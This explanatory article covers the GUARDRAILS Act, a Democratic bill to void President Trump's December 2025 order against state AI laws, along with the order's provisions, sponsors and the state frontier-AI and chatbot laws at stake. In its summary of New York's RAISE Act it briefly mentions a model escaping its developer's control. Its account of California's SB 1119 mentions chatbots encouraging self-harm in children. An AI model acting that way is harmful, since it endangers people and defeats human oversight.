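# The GUARDRAILS Act: the bill to repeal President Trump's order on state AI laws

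## The December 2025 order on state AI laws

The GUARDRAILS Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would repeal Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which President Donald Trump signed on December 11, 2025. Trump instructed federal agencies to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in court, to publish a list of the ones his administration finds most burdensome, and to withhold some federal money from the states that have them. Democrats introduced the bill in March 2026. It is one sentence long and sets no AI rules of its own, so its effect depends almost entirely on what is in the order.

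The order is about state laws because the federal government has no general AI statute and the states have acted first. In 2025, all 50 states introduced AI bills and 38 enacted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Some of these laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Others require a human to oversee certain decisions, such as whether a health insurer will approve a treatment, or require companies to check their systems for unlawful bias. A company that sells one product nationwide may therefore face different duties in different states, which critics of state regulation call the "patchwork".

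### Executive orders, statutes and preemption

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to make them, but presidents have issued them since George Washington asked his department heads for an account of their affairs. The main limit, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from Congress's research service, is that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution gives him or that Congress has delegated to him. Orders within that limit can still do a great deal, as when Harry Truman used one in 1948 to bar racial discrimination in the armed forces. The same president or any successor can easily revoke an order, and Congress can nullify its legal effect if the president relied on power that Congress had delegated.

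A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. It can bind companies, citizens and states as well as agencies, and a later president cannot revoke it alone.

The difference matters because federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a state law that conflicts with a valid federal one gives way. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, describe two ways this happens. Congress may write into a statute that it overrides state law (express preemption), or courts may infer that it does (implied preemption). Courts infer preemption where federal rules are so thorough that they leave the states no room (nuclear safety is an example), where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where the state law obstructs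 Congress's goals. Federal regulations can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency authority to issue them. In every case the courts treat the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone", and Congress passed up two chances to block state AI laws in 2025.

### The moratorium that Congress did not pass

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* noted that the bill's taxes and spending drew far more attention than the AI clause. The House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce and exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican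 who defended the moratorium, said states could still apply their ordinary laws against fraud and deception, so long as those laws did not single out AI.

The Senate could not use that text unchanged. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, and the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that are mainly not about the budget from such bills. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, states would have to observe the ban to stay eligible for additional funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal grant programme for internet access.

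Senators disagreed about how much money a state would have put at risk. Insurance Journal (2025) described the condition as applying only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, thought the wording put all $42 billion at risk. She repeated the charge in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

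Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from every state objected to the plan. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of law. The deal failed during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. On July 1, 2025, Blackburn joined Cantwell and two other senators in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

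That count overstates the opposition. The compromise had collapsed by the time of the vote, and even Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had campaigned against the moratorium, warns against concluding that almost every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. It attributes the defeat to how Cruz had to draft the text to satisfy the budget rules. Still, senators did remove a plan to make broadband money depend on a state's AI policy.

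Republicans tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said party leaders were looking to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump backed the idea on November 18, urging Congress to use the defence bill "or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban a poison pill. Some Republicans disliked it too, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida described it as a subsidy to Big Tech. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported. The text lawmakers released the following weekend did not include the ban.

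As a fallback, the White House had already circulated a six-page draft order on November 19, the day after Trump's post, under the blunter title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). After the defence bill came out without the moratorium, Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order within the week (StateScoop, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*). He signed the order on December 11.

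### The complaint against the states

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, has nine sections over three pages. In section 1, Trump objects that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; that state laws increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into their models; and that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders. He wants to work with Congress on a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, protect children, copyright holders and communities, and prevent censorship. Until that standard exists, the rest of the order is meant to curb what he calls "the most onerous and excessive laws".

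Trump named a Colorado law as his only example. The order gives no bill number, but the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* identifies the law as Senate Bill 24-205, usually known as the Colorado AI Act. It required companies that use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination resulting from an automated system's output. Trump objected that a company might have to make its model "produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups.

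Colorado passed this law in 2024, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) links the change to scrutiny from the federal government and Polis himself. The new law drops the duty of care. Instead, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains, it gives consumers certain rights and companies certain transparency and record-keeping duties when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about a person. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

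Under Section 2 of the order, US policy is to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Most of the later sections refer back to this policy, because a state law becomes a target by conflicting with it. But the policy sets no threshold, and the order does not define "onerous" or "State AI law", so officials must decide how much burden is too much. For example, a Texas law requires certain users of AI to disclose that use to consumers and bans systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The order's text does not make clear whether this law conflicts with the policy.

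### What each agency has to do

Sections 3 to 8 assign the work. The deadlines mostly run from the date of signature.

| Section | Who must act | By when | Against what kind of state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 (30 days) | Any AI law inconsistent with the policy in section 2 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | March 11, 2026 (90 days) | "Onerous" laws that conflict with the policy |
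| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the official in charge of broadband grants | March 11, 2026 (90 days) | Laws that Commerce has identified as onerous |
| 5(b) | All agencies with discretionary grants | No deadline | Any conflicting law, including those on the Commerce list or under challenge in court |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Laws on reporting and disclosure |
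| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 (90 days) | Laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | No deadline | Any conflicting law, with exceptions |

The Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a White House official, helps write the proposed statute under section 8, and the other officials must consult that adviser on almost everything else the order assigns them.

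**Lawsuits.** The AI Litigation Task Force is a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It targets laws that conflict with the administration's policy, but a court can't strike down a law for that reason alone. The order suggests the Task Force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment", which leaves room for other legal grounds. The government can sue a state directly or, as Ropes & Gray point out, file in support of a company that is already challenging a state law in court. The firm expects the states to have good answers to most of these legal arguments.

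Section 4 of the order requires the Commerce Department to identify onerous state AI laws, and two other sections depend on it. The department must also pick out laws to refer to the Task Force, though the Task Force need not wait for a referral. The list has to include at least two kinds of law. One is any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", which is how Trump sees Colorado's rule on discrimination. The other is any law that may compel developers or deployers (the companies that build AI systems and the ones that put them to use) to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution, on the theory that forced disclosure is forced speech. This second category could cover many transparency laws, and for the purposes of the list the Commerce Department, not a court, first judges whether they are constitutional.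 The department may also name state laws that it thinks promote innovation.

**Broadband money.** Section 5(a) attaches consequences to the list, and they involve broadband money from BEAD. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs BEAD and divided the money among 56 states and territories in 2023. States can spend it on building networks, and also on things like Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, training for workers and help for people who are not yet online, according to NTIA's *Broadband Equity, Access, And Deployment (BEAD) Program*. In June 2025 the Trump administration changed the programme's rules, which by its own figures saved $21 billion, about half of the total. The money left after a state has paid for its building projects is called non-deployment funds. Many Republicans were among those who wanted the states to keep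 it, according to Fierce Network's *A $20B fight looms over BEAD non-deployment funds*.

Under section 5(a), a state with a law on the Commerce list becomes ineligible for this leftover money, though not for its construction money. The Commerce Department must announce the condition in a policy notice that also describes how fragmented AI regulation threatens BEAD's networks and mission. Presumably the drafters included that requirement because a grant condition is easier to defend in court when it relates to the grant's purpose. The exclusion applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and it is unclear how much the law allows. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), omits this qualifier and describes withholding the money from any state with such laws.

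This funding condition is much like the one the Senate had removed from the budget bill five months earlier. It puts far more money at stake than the $500 million fund that Insurance Journal described, and it did not need a vote in Congress. The NTIA has been slow to apply it. On March 6, 2026, five days before the notice was due, the agency's head, Arielle Roth, said in a statement that it needed more time to settle its guidance on the savings (NTIA, 2026).

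Section 5(b) extends beyond broadband to every discretionary grant programme, meaning grants that an agency has some freedom to award or refuse. It tells agencies to "assess" their programmes and "determine whether" they may require states to agree not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Nothing else in the order comes as close to a moratorium, since a state that signed would be agreeing to suspend its own law, perhaps for a few years. But Section 5(b) does not require any agency to impose these conditions.

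The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate and international communications, must open a proceeding to consider a national standard for what companies report and disclose about their AI models. Such a standard would override any state law that conflicts with it. State transparency laws are the obvious target. The commission may decide against a standard. Its deadline doesn't start running until the Commerce Department publishes its list, so a delay at Commerce would also delay the FCC.

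The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chairman has to issue a policy statement, a public account of how an agency reads a statute, on how that ban applies to AI models. The White House's argument is that if a model gives an accurate answer that happens to favour one group over another, and a state law makes the company change it, the company is then giving its customers something untrue. Deceiving customers violates the Federal Trade Commission Act, so the company cannot obey both laws, and federal law overrides the state law. Trump left the FTC less room than the FCC, which is to determine "whether" to adopt a standard. The FTC's statement must explain the circumstances in which such state laws "are preempted", which implies that there are some.

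### The proposed statute and its exceptions

Section 8 of the order requires the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and the president's science adviser to jointly draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal statute preempting state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. In March 2026, the administration published a legislative framework, which *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) summarises.

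The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or computing and data-centre infrastructure. The infrastructure protection does not cover generally applicable permitting reforms, so a federal statute could still override state rules on how developers get permission to build. A fourth item, "other topics as shall be determined", lets the White House add to the list.

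The order's exception for state child safety laws applies only to the statute Trump wants Congress to pass, although Lennett describes it as a carve-out in the order itself. The exceptions limit what the two advisers may recommend, and sections 3 to 7 contain no similar wording. Under the text, the Task Force could sue over a state law on children and chatbots, and the Commerce Department could put it on the list. The omission may not matter much in practice, because suing over child safety would be awkward for an administration that had just promised to protect children, but the exceptions give state laws no legal protection from the order.

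### No state law suspended

Section 9 contains the general provisions found at the end of most executive orders. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has given them. The order does not change agencies' statutory authority, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

None of the order's nine sections suspends, voids or amends a state law. Each operative instruction directs a federal official to sue, list, assess, consult, propose or open a proceeding. The order therefore falls well short of the "ONE RULE" that Trump promised three days before he signed it. It also differs from the 2025 moratorium, which would have directly barred states from enforcing their laws. A state can lose a lawsuit or a grant as a result of the order, and the prospect of either may persuade its legislators to back down.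 Ropes & Gray advises that the order has no preemptive force of its own, and that businesses covered by a state law must keep complying with it until a court invalidates it.

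## What the GUARDRAILS Act says and who introduced it

The GUARDRAILS Act's full name is the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards Act. The U.S. House version of the *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) has two sections, and the first contains only the name. The second, a single sentence, provides that the December order "shall have no force or effect" and forbids the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, enforce, or carry out" the order.

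### The operative sentence

Voiding the order would release federal officials from its instructions. For example, the attorney general would no longer have to maintain a unit for suing states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department would no longer have to list the state laws it considers onerous. State laws would stay as they are, because the order never suspended any. The bill gives no starting date, so it would take effect as soon as it became law, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 8031*.

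Members of Congress use the phrase "no force or effect" against other orders too. On May 7, 2026, Representative Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 8666, which would give Executive Order 14399 no force or effect, as congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) shows. Lynch's bill identifies that order by number, while the GUARDRAILS Act identifies the December order by title and date, probably because the drafters finished before the order had a number.

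The spending ban covers staff time as well as grants and contracts, because agencies pay their staff with federal money. A government lawyer, for example, could not work on a lawsuit to carry out the order. But the ban applies only to spending on this order, and an agency may have other grounds for doing the same work. Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress about pending bills, expects that agencies may have to change or end what they are doing, or else "justify their work under some other law or authority". Legisletter notes that the ban has no exceptions or transition period, but goes a little too far in inferring that work already under way would have to stop if it relied on federal funds.

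### What the bill leaves out

The bill would not replace the order with AI standards, a new regulator or deadlines for new rules. It contains no penalties, even for officials who ignore its spending ban, although an existing law, the Antideficiency Act, already forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Legisletter lists companies worried about complying with the December order among the bill's beneficiaries, but the order instructs only federal officials, so companies have nothing in it to comply with.

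The bill would not stop Trump from signing a new order with the same instructions, because it names one order by title and date and would not apply to another. It has no ban on reissuing the order, unlike the Congressional Review Act. When Congress rejects a federal agency's regulation under that act, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a later law authorises it.

The bill also leaves Congress free to preempt state AI laws by statute. It could not bind a later Congress anyway, but the omission fits what several sponsors want. In the announcement from Representative Beyer's office, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, Representative Ted Lieu of California said he would welcome an administration effort to work with Congress on a federal AI framework. The bill's lead sponsor, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, defended the states'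 freedom to act "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI". He has proposed federal rules in other bills, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. A member of Congress could therefore consistently support both the GUARDRAILS Act and a later national law overriding the states.

Two phrases in the sponsors' announcements could mislead readers about what the bill would repeal. The order imposes no moratorium, though Beyer's office called it a "White House AI Moratorium" and Senator Murphy's office used the same word in *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*. Both offices also wrote that the bill would prohibit the order from "taking effect", but the order had already been in effect for more than three months and several of its deadlines had passed, so the bill could only end it.

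### From the draft to the two bills

A House draft of the bill, *The GUARDRAILS Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is stamped 4:42 p.m. on December 12, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order. It names only Beyer, and its operative sentence is identical to the one he later introduced. *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself*, a news story published the same day, quoted Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii promising to introduce "a full repeal of this order in the coming days".

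Beyer introduced the bill as H.R. 8031 on March 20, 2026, fourteen weeks after the date stamped on the draft. He had not changed the operative sentence in that time, so drafting does not explain the wait. He may have been collecting cosponsors or waiting for an occasion. One came that same week, when the White House published its National AI Policy Framework, with a renewed call for Congress to preempt state AI laws. In his announcement, Beyer presented the framework as further evidence that the administration wanted to remove state laws without putting enforceable protections in their place.

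Schatz followed on March 26 with S. 4216, the Senate companion to the House bill. A Senate draft, the U.S. Congress's *GUARDRAILS Act*, is labeled "2nd Session", meaning the second year of a Congress, so Senate staff evidently prepared it in 2026. The official Senate text, the U.S. Congress's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026), has the same operative sentence as the House bill. The wording of the two bills differs only in the section that names them, where the House text has "or as the" before the short title and the Senate text has "or the". If both chambers passed their versions, they would have no substantive differences to reconcile.

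The official text dates the House bill's introduction to March 20, a Friday, but some accounts give other dates. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that it was introduced on a Wednesday. The March 24 announcement from Representative McClain Delaney's office, *Rep. McClain Delaney Joins Colleagues Introducing Legislation* (2026), is consistent with the official date because it places the introduction in the previous week.

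The GUARDRAILS Act is also easy to confuse with the AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), a separate Senate bill.

### The sponsors

Beyer co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, served on a bipartisan House task force on AI, and was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning when he introduced the bill. Four other House Democrats led it with him: Lieu, Doris Matsui and Sara Jacobs, all of California, and April McClain Delaney of Maryland. Matsui has a stake in the order's funding condition because she is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that handles communications and technology. In the announcement, she called its threat to states' broadband money "illegal coercion".

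Another 29 members joined them on the first day, for a total of 34 sponsors including Beyer. One of the 29, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is the District of Columbia's delegate and cannot vote on the House floor. Ten of the 34 are from California, and none is from Colorado, the only state whose law Trump singled out in the order.

In its announcement, Beyer's office listed John Larson of Connecticut among the original cosponsors, but the official text lists Rick Larsen of Washington instead. The official text takes precedence for the original list, though both men now support the bill. A later list on LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, a page that tracks the House bill, keeps Larsen in his original place and adds Larson and Nikema Williams of Georgia at the end.

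Schatz introduced the bill in the Senate with Chris Coons and Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Andy Kim of New Jersey and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois. The Congressional Record lists the same six senators. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that received the bill, is not among them, although she opposed the 2025 moratorium.

Every sponsor in either chamber is a Democrat. The financial-data site Quiver Quantitative carried a press release headlined *Matsui and Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump Administration's AI Moratorium*, but the site's own summary described the members as Democrats. Republicans helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, but none had signed on to either version of the bill by late June 2026.

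### Markey's earlier and narrower bill

Before Schatz introduced his bill, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced S. 3557 against the order on December 17, 2025, six days after the signing. The *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* forbids the use of federal funds to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order. The second part of the GUARDRAILS Act's operative sentence is almost the same but adds "or carry out", a difference that seems unlikely to affect any spending. Markey's bill has no clause declaring the order void.

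Senator Markey had a practical reason to write a bill that deals only with funding. On the day he introduced it, he also filed it as an amendment to appropriations legislation, the bills through which Congress funds the government, according to his office's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump's Executive Order* (2025). Broadband Breakfast, a news site on internet policy, reported that he would push for a vote as part of any appropriations legislation. Congress has to pass such bills to keep agencies open, so an amendment can become law even if the committee in charge of the subject never takes up the original bill. Spending bills also commonly limit what agencies may do with their money, whereas Senate rules discourage amendments that would add new general law to those bills. A clause voiding an executive order would be more open to objection under those rules.

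The GUARDRAILS Act differs from Markey's funding ban mainly in being more permanent. A funding ban alone would leave the order in force but stop officials from spending money to carry it out. If the ban ended, they could resume work without Trump having to sign anything. Bans in annual spending bills usually lapse with the fiscal year, so Congress would have to keep renewing Markey's if it passed as part of one. His bill has no end date and would last longer if Congress passed it separately, but a later Congress could repeal it and leave the order intact. If Congress voided the order, a president who wanted it back would have to issue a new one.

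The extra clause would also cover the policy declaration in section 2 of the order, which a funding ban would leave in place because it costs nothing to maintain. The two bills would differ little in their daily effect on Justice or Commerce Department staff, who could not work on the order at public expense under either one.

The spending ban is also worth keeping because Congress's authority to nullify an order is less clear where the president relied on his own constitutional powers rather than delegated ones. Trump could argue that directing the attorney general to bring lawsuits is one of those powers. If a court agreed, the nullification clause might fail for that instruction. The spending ban has a firmer basis in Congress's control over federal spending, though a president might contest it too. The sponsors do not explain in their announcements why they used both clauses, but including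 both means that one could still apply if the other failed.

Markey's bill drew more Senate cosponsors than Schatz's. The American Institute of Physics tracking page *States' Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* lists nine Democrats and one independent, twice as many cosponsors as S. 4216 had in June 2026. Markey was not among the cosponsors of Schatz's bill, and in a later statement from his office, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Executive Order*, he was still urging Congress to pass his own. The two bills do not conflict, so a senator could support both.

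### In committee

H.R. 8031 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Judiciary Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction, though they have only one sentence to consider. Energy and Commerce deals with broadband and consumer protection, and Judiciary oversees the Justice Department, so the December order falls partly under each. Legisletter counted six cosponsors among the 54 members of Energy and Commerce and two among the 42 members of Judiciary. Most Democrats on both committees had not signed on.

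The two Senate bills went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, largely controls which bills it considers, and he has little reason to choose these because he wrote the Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium. According to Legisletter's *S. 4216*, three of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored Schatz's bill by June 2026, and the bill had not moved since the day he introduced it. Markey's bill had not moved either when the site updated its page on *S. 3557* in April.

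By June 23, 2026, LegiScan listed 35 cosponsors for the House bill, the original 33 plus Larson and Williams. That is roughly one in six House Democrats. Legisletter describes this as a meaningful base of support, but it is modest when supporting the bill only means rejecting a Trump order. On September 1, Modern Action still listed the bill as in committee with no vote scheduled, and the last recorded action was the March 20 referral. All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers.

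## The case for repealing the order

Supporters of the GUARDRAILS Act made most of their case before Trump signed the order. On November 26, 2025, a week after the White House circulated its draft, 81 House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both chambers opposing both the draft and the moratorium that Republicans were then trying to add to the defence bill. Their letter (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025) is still the fullest statement of the argument. It has more than twice as many signatories as the bill has sponsors.

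### The gap that Congress has left

The signatories mainly argued that states are doing a job Congress has not done. They wrote that the federal government had not enacted "or even seriously discuss[ed]" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability, while deepfakes, scams and biased automated systems were already harming people. They also cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT.

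Federal law does provide some protection. In 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to build on it. Matsui's later claim that there are "no meaningful federal protections" is therefore too strong, but the letter's narrower claim that no comprehensive law exists remains correct.

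Beyer made the same argument on the day of the signing, in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order* (2025). He added that blocking state laws would make Congress less likely to act, which he called the order's "unstated goal". He didn't explain how, but companies that face several state laws plausibly have a reason to ask Congress for a single national one, and to accept some duties in exchange. They would lose that reason if the states backed down. But Congress passed no general AI law in the years when nobody was threatening the states, so state pressure has not achieved much so far.

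States can also revise their rules faster than Congress can. The House Democrats cited Utah, which passed disclosure rules for generative AI in 2024 and amended them a year later to deal with mental-health chatbots. This is the old argument that states are "laboratories of democracy". But the letter does not mention that companies have to keep up with every revision.

The signatories also cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence that people want rules, but not that they want states to write them, so a supporter of a national law could cite the same number.

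### Four of the laws at stake

Three of the most important state laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The first was California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework (a written account of how they manage catastrophic risks) and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. It also extends protections for whistleblowers.

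New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order. She had negotiated changes with the legislature, and she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The extreme risks in question are single incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with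 a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but private citizens get no right to sue.

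Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk SLG reported. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main addition as an annual audit of each large developer by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires. The Senate's engrossed text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

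Lawyers disagree about whether these three laws add up to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say the Illinois act adds to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. The texts support the second view, at least for now. New York and the Illinois Senate defined catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and both allowed developers to meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once one exists and the state has designated it. That fits the sponsors' claim that states are acting until Congress does. Illinois legislators evidently see some merit in the argument against patchworks, because their law stops local governments from regulating AI.

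The House Democrats pointed out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of it. The companies' approval suggests that the law is not very burdensome for them. But the New York legislature notes that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring frameworks would add little to their work. Their approval of SB 53 is weaker evidence of how they would respond to audits.

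California's newest law on companion chatbots is much more detailed. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which legislators named after Adam Raine. It replaces the rules for minors in a 2025 law, SB 243, which required operators to tell minors that they were talking to an AI and to remind them to take breaks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) explains. The final text, available on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies most of its duties to operators that let under-18s use their chatbots. From July 1, 2027, they must:

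- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or claiming to be conscious;
- limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings.

Independent auditors will check compliance, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. An operator that sees a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported a slightly broader duty to alert parents whenever a chatbot detects such a threat. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,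 supported the law.

Only one of these four laws, SB 53, was in force in early December 2026, so most of the protection the bill's supporters fear losing had not yet taken effect.

### Removing protections without replacing them

Representative Beyer's office argued that the order would "kill responsible safety reforms" without any federal requirements to replace them. The office is right about the lack of federal requirements, since the order imposes no duty on any AI company. But "kill" is an overstatement, because the order did not suspend any state law, and New York, Illinois and California all enacted new ones after Trump signed it.

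Schatz seems to have noticed the problem. In the House announcement, he objected to "preventing" states from regulating AI. In his office's later announcement of his own bill, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*, he objected to "discouraging" them, which is more accurate.

There is some evidence from Republican states that legislators have been discouraged from passing AI laws. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that a Utah AI bill died in the 2026 session after the White House sent a memo opposing it. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo caused enough confusion "to doom it". In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

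These cases support the sponsors' argument less than they appear to. The order tells officials to identify existing laws, but both cases involved bills. The White House could have sent its memo without the order, although the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant presumably made legislators take the memo more seriously.

### Lawsuits and broadband money

Matsui calls the order's methods "illegal coercion." She objects that it threatens states with costly lawsuits and the loss of broadband money that Congress provided to connect people to affordable internet. Beyer thinks this pressure probably violates the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

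Whether he is right depends on how courts treat conditions on federal grants. But the objection has force even if the condition is lawful. Congress created BEAD to expand internet access, and Trump's order would attach a condition much like the one the Senate removed in 2025. The condition would also hurt the wrong people, since residents who need help getting online would lose the funding because their state legislature passed an AI law. The House Democrats made this point in their letter, writing that such conditions would "punish communities for insisting on reasonable safeguards".

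They also warned that tying BEAD to AI policy would delay essential projects. That concern was fair under the broadest reading of the 2025 moratorium, but it applies less to the order, which does not affect construction money.

The complaint about lawsuits is weaker. The federal government may ask a court to strike down a state law it believes is invalid, and a state with a sound law can win. But the state can't as easily recover the time and money it spends defending itself, a loss that matters more to Utah than to California.

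### Where the sponsors differ

When the House bill was introduced, Ted Lieu said that Congress has the responsibility to set a national framework and that any attempt by Trump to create laws by executive order is "a sham". His statement did not mention the states.

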